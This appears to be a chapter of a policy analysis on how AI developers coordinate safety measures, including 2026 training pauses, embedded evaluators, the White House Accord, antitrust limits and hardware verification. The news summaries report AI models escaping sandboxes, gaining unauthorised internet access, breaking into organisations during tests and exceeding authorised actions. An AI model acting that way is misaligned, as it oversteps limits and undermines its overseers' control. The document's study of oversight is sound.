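Karnofsky prefers public goals to binding commitments, and Anthropic has met some of these goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated system for finding ways around its filters against biological weapons, and finished it in October 2026, nearly three months early. But Anthropic set this goal and judged whether it had met it, and the system is useful to Anthropic whatever its rivals do. Meeting this goal is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic would meet a goal that makes sense only if rivals join in.

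### Pauses and delays in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work in 2026 without an agreement that rivals would do the same.

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on models it meant to release. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the pause came after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It also paused its largest planned training run and restarted it on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. PYMNTS, a business news site, titled its report *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, which suggests that not every rival followed.

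On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A month earlier, the company had revealed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

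During that pause, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

All these steps concerned the safety of the developers' own systems, which even a self-interested developer has reason to improve whatever its rivals do. The pauses are therefore weak evidence about whether a company would invest in a measure whose benefits depend mostly on its rivals adopting it too.

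Anthropic's next delay is better evidence. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its latest model from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay, which will last at least six weeks and longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is more than a third of a four-month lead.

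Even this delay benefited Anthropic itself. The company moved staff to safety and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). It had also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and withheld new models from the public.

Amodei also announced a measure that comes closer to pure pacing. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, so the wait Anthropic has adopted alone is about a sixth to a quarter as long. UNN attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors.

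The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits add up to 84 days, and the actual delay would be at most that, because Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to about 12 to 18 months.

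It's hard to tell how much these decisions hurt the developers. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, as The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports, but the company gives this as a reason for common standards, so it has an interest in stressing the harm. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay. The company had been listed for less than two weeks and its share price was volatile, so one day's rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, though it does suggest they weren't alarmed by it.

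There is little sign that any of these pauses led a rival to pause. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in August, but each had trouble with its own models. The companies have mostly responded to one another by proposing joint action. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival developers, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

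On the same day as Amodei's announcement, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI can surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each new capability threshold. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that common standards are meant to let developers be cautious without falling behind their rivals. OpenAI also said that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

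Developers would want a common rule in either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, so these proposals don't show which one the companies are in. We could tell only by seeing whether a developer adopted a costly measure after its rivals had, without being forced to. The pauses of 2026 were too short, and too closely tied to each company's own problems, to show this.

### Has one company's policy spread to others?

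In 2023, Anthropic hoped that other companies would copy its policy. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that some companies introduced filters like its own against biological weapons. By March 2026, Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies with such frameworks.

Governments were also asking developers for safety policies. Britain asked leading developers to set out theirs before it hosted an international summit on AI safety in November 2023, and OpenAI published the first version of its framework a month after the summit. Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024, a few days before a summit in Seoul at which 16 companies promised to produce such frameworks. Each of the 11 may have been following Anthropic's example, keeping a promise to governments, or both.

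California, New York and the European Union have since passed laws on safety frameworks for developers of the most capable models, so a company that has one in late 2026 may only be obeying the law. However, Williams and Freund note that these laws built on the voluntary frameworks. Anthropic's policy may therefore have influenced its rivals partly through legislation, which is slower than imitation but reaches companies that would never have adopted a framework voluntarily.

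Why rivals adopted policies like Anthropic's matters to a developer deciding whether to go first. If they copied Anthropic because customers and recruits valued its policy, they may copy the next measure too. If they acted because governments pressed them, they are less likely to follow when governments are more concerned with competitiveness and growth. Anthropic described American policy that way in February 2026.

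Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives evidence that rivals directly imitate Anthropic. He writes that many recruits have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Almost every time, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates mention it. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but suspects that candidates who want to seem a good fit for Anthropic may praise the practice whether or not it influenced them, which could lead rivals to overestimate how much it matters to recruits. Amodei is also describing the success of his own strategy, and a company can become more interested in a practice without adopting it.

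Companies have found it easier to adopt a policy than to carry out its costly parts. In July 2023, several leading developers made voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, sharing information about risks and securing model weights, and others joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 of these companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. On securing model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

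Some of the zeros may reflect secrecy rather than neglect, since a company may protect its weights well without disclosing how. But rivals can't see undisclosed security either, so it gives no evidence to a developer that is waiting to see whether the others have done their part.

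## How can one actor make adoption by the others more likely?

A developer that protects its weights well but tells nobody misses a chance to influence its rivals. Each rival makes the same calculation as the developer, and adopts a measure if *p*, its estimate of the chance that all the others adopt, is greater than (*c* + *d* − *v* − *g*) / (*h* + *d*). One developer can therefore encourage the rest by giving them reason to raise their estimates or by lowering this threshold.

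The table uses the earlier example of five developers with comparable models. Adopting safeguards costs a developer 1 (*c*), brings it a private return of 0.4 (*v*), and loses it 0.3 in business if any rival abstains (*d*). The shared benefits, *g* and *h*, are still 0.2 and 1.0.

| What one developer does | What changes for each rival | Break-even probability | Reliability needed from each developer still undecided |
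|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 0.54 | 86% |
| Adopts first, where the others can see it | Three uncertain partners instead of four | 0.54 | 81% |
| Offers to make up any business that adopters lose | *d* falls to 0 | 0.40 | 80% |
| Persuades insurers to charge adopters 0.3 less | *v* rises to 0.7 | 0.31 | 74% |
| Publishes a method that halves the cost | *c* falls to 0.5 | 0.15 | 63% |

Halving the cost helps most here, because adopters bear it whatever their rivals do. If a published method brought the cost below 0.3, every developer would gain by adopting, even if it knew that a rival would refuse. These effects also reinforce one another, because a rival that needs less persuading is more likely to adopt, which gives the others reason to raise their estimates of the chance that it will.

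### Going first where the others can see

Suppose one of the five landowners repairs his stretch of dyke while the others watch. Each self-interested neighbour now depends on three uncertain repairs instead of four, so he needs each remaining owner to be 79% reliable instead of 84%. After two repairs the figure is 71%, and after three it is 50%. Once four stretches are sound, the last owner repairs his own.

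If the owners choose in turn and know one another's payoffs, the first can reason backwards. The last owner will repair if the other four have, so the fourth will repair if the first three have, and so on back to the first. Real neighbours are less predictable, but even if each is only 90% likely to follow, there is a 66% chance that all four will, and the first owner needs only a 50% chance to make repairing worthwhile.

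Choosing first also helps an actor that wants to free-ride. If repairing any four of the five stretches is enough, the first owner can announce that he won't repair his. All four of the other owners' repairs are then needed, so they make them, and he gets 2 while each of them gets 1. A developer that thinks its rivals can manage without it has the same reason to refuse early and publicly.

Rivals are more likely to follow some developers' examples than others'. Amodei thinks a leading company can do more to push its rivals towards better safety practices, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

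### Refunds and assurance contracts

An actor that doesn't want to go first can offer to contribute only if the others do. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) describes a hypothetical town that must raise a dyke to six feet before a river floods. The mayor announces that work will start only if everyone in town agrees to help. Under this arrangement, called an assurance contract, nobody wastes labour on a dyke that is too low.

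For the landowners, it works like the refund that Palfrey and Rosenthal analysed, so signing would be worthwhile however unlikely the others were to sign, if it took no effort. But signing usually takes some effort. If walking to the town hall lowers an owner's payoff by 0.05, he goes only if he thinks there is more than a 5% chance that all four neighbours will sign, which requires each to be at least 47% likely to sign. That threshold is much lower than 84%, but everyone staying at home is still an equilibrium.

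Tabarrok's answer was to pay people who sign a contract that then fails. Suppose one of the five owners makes this offer to her four neighbours. If all four sign, everyone repairs, including her. If anyone refuses, nobody has to repair, and she pays 0.1 to each neighbour who signed. Each neighbour then faces these payoffs:

| The other three neighbours | Sign | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| All sign | 1 | 0 |
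| At least one refuses | 0.1 | 0 |

Signing is better in both rows, so a self-interested neighbour should sign whatever he expects the others to do. Game theorists call such a choice dominant, which is why Tabarrok named this a dominant assurance contract. If all four neighbours see this, they sign and she pays them nothing. If one doesn't sign, she pays the other three 0.3 in total. She gains 1 if the plan succeeds, so the offer is worth making if the chance that all four sign is above about 23%.

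In Tabarrok's own version, an entrepreneur makes the offer for profit. She could charge each of the five owners 1.2, repair the whole dyke for 5 and keep the remaining 1. Competition from other entrepreneurs would push her price down towards the cost.

The contract works this well only if all five owners must sign. If four signatures are enough, an owner who expects the other four to sign does better by refusing. Expecting the contract to fail still can't make it fail, because an owner who expects that should sign and collect the payment. In every equilibrium in which owners don't randomise, exactly four sign and the dyke holds.

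A bigger difficulty is that the organiser may not know what the good is worth to each person. An owner who values a sound dyke at only 0.5 will refuse to sign if he expects the others to sign, and the organiser then has to pay those who did. Tabarrok considers a case where people's valuations are private and spread evenly between zero and some maximum. In a large group, the organiser's most profitable contract then succeeds only about half the time, even if the good costs nothing to produce.

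### Nobody can refund a lost lead

AI developers could sign an assurance contract that would require them to slow down only if all of them signed, so the others would lose nothing if one refused. But a company that signed and secretly carried on might gain months on its rivals, and they could not recover that time. Cash compensation could replace some of their lost sales, but it would have to be enormous if being first decided who dominated the industry.

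Under the contract, a developer can therefore be sure that its rivals will sign, but not that they will comply. With the figures above, it gains 0.6 by adopting safeguards if all four rivals comply and loses 0.7 if any of them doesn't, so adopting is still worthwhile only if the chance that all four comply is at least about 54%.

Developers can shrink that loss by moving in small steps. Suppose they divide the measure into ten stages, and each developer checks on the others before starting the next. If a rival cheats from the start, an honest developer loses only 0.07 before it stops. It should then begin if the chance that all four rivals comply is above about 10%, which means each rival needs to be only 57% likely to comply, instead of 86%.

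A pause could be split into one-week stages. The checks would have to be quick, since Fudenberg and Koh found that pacing breaks down if capabilities stay hidden for too long. A patient cheat could also comply until the last stage.

### Tipping

A developer may not have to persuade all its rivals. In the early 2000s, the economists Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal studied a problem they called interdependent security. An airline can screen its own passengers' bags, but a bomb may still reach its planes in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't. Each airline therefore gains more from its own screening when more of the others screen, because a transferred bag is less likely to contain a bomb. As a result, persuading a few airlines to screen can lead the rest to do the same.

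AI containment has a similar structure. In the earlier example, each of five developers had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and containment cut that to 1%. Suppose a catastrophe would cost every developer 100, and containment costs 7.

| Other developers that already have containment | What containment is worth to one more developer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 7.9 |
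| 4 | 8.6 |

If no developer has containment, a self-interested developer won't pay 7 for it, because it would be worth only 5.9 to them. Once two developers have it, it is worth at least 7.1 to each of the other three, so they buy it too. One-off payments of 1.1 to the first developer and 0.6 to the second would be enough to get those two to buy it. Those two would need no further help, because containment is worth 8.6 to each of them once everyone has it. If it cost 6.4 instead of 7, persuading one developer to buy it would lead all the others to do the same.

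An impartial developer would adopt containment without any payment, since it counts the 5.9 that each of the five gains. It would then have to persuade only one rival.

Which rival the actor persuades also matters. Suppose one of the five developers has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe and the other four still have 10% each. If the riskiest developer adopts containment, the value of containment to each of the others rises from 4.6 to 6.5. If one of the other four adopts it instead, the value to the remaining three rises only to 5.1. The riskiest developer also has the most to gain from containing its own systems, so if it hasn't done so, it probably doubts the danger. Persuading it with evidence may then cost less than paying it to adopt containment.

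A few owners can't tip the others into repairing the dyke by going first. Even when two stretches are sound, a third owner has no reason to repair his own unless he believes that the remaining two owners will repair theirs.

### Matching the lowest contribution

In the weakest-link game, each player did best by choosing the same number as the lowest of the others, but had to guess what that would be. Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2026), in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, let players commit to a rule instead of a number. The best rule is to match the lowest number that anyone else chooses. A player who follows it never wastes effort by going above that number, but is still committed to choosing 7 if everyone else does.

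In the versions of the game that Gudmundsson and Hougaard class as high-risk, this rule is weakly dominant as long as no opponent responds to higher contributions by contributing less. That means it never does worse than any other rule and sometimes does better.

Regan's objection to conditional instructions applies here too. If five players each have a rule to match the lowest choice among the others, their rules are satisfied whether everyone chooses 1 or everyone chooses 7. Gudmundsson and Hougaard assume that players focus on the best outcome consistent with the rules. They suggest using smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that nobody can alter once they are running. Each player would deposit money and submit a rule. The program would then find an outcome consistent with all the rules, transfer the money and return whatever was left. If the program picks the best such outcome, nobody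 has to wait for anyone else to start.

For public goods on which players would rather free-ride, a different proposed rule is that each player matches the average of the others' contributions, rounded down. Suppose four of five players follow this rule and start at 10, while the fifth always gives 0. Each of the four sees an average of 7.5, so they drop to 7, then to 5, 3, 2, 1 and finally 0. The free-rider then has no contributions to benefit from, so he would do better to contribute too.

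A program can move deposits, but it can't verify what happens inside a data centre, so developers who put up money against a safety promise would still need someone they all trusted to report whether each had kept it. Matching the lowest contribution is also a bad rule for containment, because one careless developer would give the other four an excuse to drop precautions that work well even if that developer doesn't take them.

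### The pacing proposals of autumn 2026

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, published an open letter asking every laboratory to pause large training runs for six months. The letter offered none of the devices described above. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that no laboratory could be confident the others would follow.

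Anthropic made a more conditional offer in June 2026, in an essay that Felstead quotes. The company expected to slow or temporarily halt its work, provided that its closest competitors "also did so in a verifiable manner". Several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need to be able to check on the others. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa did not think this was a genuine call to slow down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The conditions were so demanding that Anthropic risked little by making the offer.

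In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
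- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. This avoids a deadlock in which every developer waits for the others.

The same day, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would let in evaluators on similar terms. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* also reports a more cautious endorsement from Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI. He thought that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A rival that researches at full speed and only delays its releases keeps its lead, so such an agreement would do little to reassure a developer that had slowed its research.

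On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Donald Trump. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team test those controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the whole system. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign.

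Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as pressing ahead while the companies police themselves. The accord sets no limit on speed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it also creates no common auditor or testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and tests, which makes the results hard for rivals to compare.

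| Proposal | Does it depend on rivals? | Can outsiders check it? | Is it legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June offer to pause | Yes | Only after someone builds a way to verify pauses | No |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | No | Largely, through the evaluators' reports | No law requires them |
| OpenAI's matching pledge | No, though it followed Anthropic's | Partly | No law requires it |
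| White House Accord | No | Partly, through auditors that each company chooses | No |
| Joint limits on the rate of progress | Yes | Not yet | Only if governments make them so |

### What the companies have done since

Anthropic has kept much of its promise. By 15 October, six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute, but it can't veto their findings. They still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish.

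Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval before it publishes anything.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators can see some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, such as unfinished models, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation requires. OpenAI described this as a first phase, with longer embedded engagements to come, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

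Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Apollo has a team of six for four months. Its researchers can publish what they learn from talking to OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

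By December, Mowshowitz had concluded that neither company was providing the full access it had promised, because even a well-meaning developer has trade secrets to protect. The companies also choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient.

Even so, the evaluators are the clearest case so far of one developer's first move prompting a rival to follow. Within a day, OpenAI promised to match Anthropic, and about two months later it had begun a weaker version. OpenAI was also under pressure after its agents attacked Hugging Face, so Anthropic's example may not have been the main cause. A developer that brings in evaluators gives up some secrecy and staff time but very little of its lead, so the same approach may not work for a measure that would delay it by months.

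Some critics think evaluators will achieve little without penalties. Amodei compared evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that banks listen to supervisors because governments can punish the banks. A report from METR can embarrass Anthropic but can't stop a training run. Rivals can still learn from it whether Anthropic is keeping its word, which they need to know before they risk slowing down themselves.

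Amodei agrees that voluntary action is not enough. In November, he proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit self-improvement and the pace of development. Such a law would raise *p* for every developer at once, because even the least willing rival would have to comply.

Some critics are suspicious of the plan for this reason. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes it as a classic way of raising rivals' costs, because a burden that Anthropic has already accepted becomes an advantage once the state imposes it on everyone else. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that established companies could bear such rules far more easily than new companies could.

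A sincere developer and a cynical one would ask for the same law, so the request is weak evidence about Amodei's motives. The law's details matter more, because a rule that applied only to frontier models would spare most newcomers, while one that required every small company to house a team of evaluators would protect the incumbents.

### Antitrust law

An agreement to slow down may be illegal in the United States even if every developer wants it. The Sherman Act forbids agreements among competitors that restrain trade. Courts judge most such agreements by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they rule a few kinds illegal, including agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification. Felstead points out that a joint pause is in form an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

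He compares three versions of a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed. Under the scheme, evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses, the other developers stop work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

Developers face little legal risk if each decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, because they have made no agreement with each other. The risk is greatest if they all sign a formal agreement to pause. An arrangement with intermediate risk is for each developer to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend than a formal agreement, but a court might still treat it as a joint restriction because one company's failed test would reduce another company's output.

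The law therefore penalises the features that would make a pause trustworthy, such as commitments, notifications, checks and punishments for cheating, because they also help to prove that an agreement exists. A pause without any of them is lawful, but each developer has to guess what the others will do.

Courts may not accept safety as a defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, a professional body argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers must also consider years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and state prosecutors who need not follow federal policy.

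A developer can encourage its rivals without antitrust risk by adopting a safety measure alone, publishing its methods and letting evaluators report on its conduct. A public offer to pause if competitors do is less clearly safe, because the Federal Trade Commission has brought cases against companies for inviting a competitor to collude, even when the competitor did not accept.

The federal authorities could reduce the uncertainty by explaining which kinds of safety cooperation they would judge on their merits, and they have opened an inquiry into their guidance on agreements between competitors. Felstead's cleanest solution is for Congress to require developers to stop at specified danger thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. He thinks this is unlikely to happen soon.

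An antitrust exemption for the companies would be quicker but more open to abuse. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for one a ruse. Felstead also opposes a general exemption and wants a narrow one with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion. Joint limits on the rate of progress clearly need some exemption of this kind, but embedded evaluators do not.

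### Verification and hardware

Embedded evaluators could help most by making developers' promises believable. Suppose each of four rivals is 80% likely to keep an agreement on safeguards. The chance that all four keep it is only 41%, and with the figures used earlier, a self-interested developer loses 0.17 on average by joining. Suppose also that evaluators catch three quarters of cheats before an honest developer has spent anything, and that it can withdraw when they do. The developer then gains 0.17 on average by joining, even though its rivals are no more likely to keep the agreement.

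Some promises are much harder to check than others. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that the 1963 test ban treaty prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, because other countries could not reliably detect those from a distance. Amodei takes Cold War missile limits as a model for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre training a more capable successor looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions.

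An evaluator working inside a developer's offices can tell whether it has adopted a safety measure, if the developer shows her everything. Limits on something measurable, such as computing power, would be easier to check from outside, but developers could get around them by using that computing power more efficiently.

Hardware might reduce the need for trust. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips should occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors could later check whether the records on a sample of chips matched the training runs the developer had declared. They would not have to see the model itself, which would help protect trade secrets.

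Other researchers have suggested chips that stop working on large jobs unless somebody renews their licence. Developers could then commit to a pause in advance by agreeing not to renew, and none of them could secretly carry on with those chips. This comes closest to a self-enforcing promise. However, inspectors would have to know where all the relevant chips were, owners might tamper with them, and chips already in data centres may lack the necessary features. Also, a fingerprint shows which training run took place, but not whether the resulting model is safe.

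### Rivals abroad

A law or agreement in the United States would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei proposes slowing down at home and using export controls to keep advanced chips from China, so that American developers keep enough of a lead to do this safely. He also proposes talks with China in four stages, which *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes as starting with a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons and ending with a full pause.

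Export controls may lengthen the lead, but they give a rival no reason to want a pause. The New Indian Express draws on a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the leader may pause while the laggard races to catch up. In the model, that situation ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when its supply of chips is cut.

This fits the earlier calculation, in which the limit for a developer whose rival pauses falls as the developer comes to see a catastrophe as worse. Sharing evidence about dangerous incidents could therefore do more than withholding chips to bring a foreign rival into an agreement.

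Neither the US nor the Chinese government readily accepted pacing. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The two countries did agree in late September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel doesn't commit either country to slow down, but they could use it to share evidence that changes a rival's estimate of the danger.

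Developers could also be clearer about what they would do if everyone joined in. In June, Anthropic said it expected to pause if its rivals verifiably did so. In November, Amodei wrote that pausing was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz would like him to say whether he would want a pause that included all the relevant parties. From his answer, rivals would learn whether convincing Anthropic that they would stop too would be enough to bring it into a full pause.
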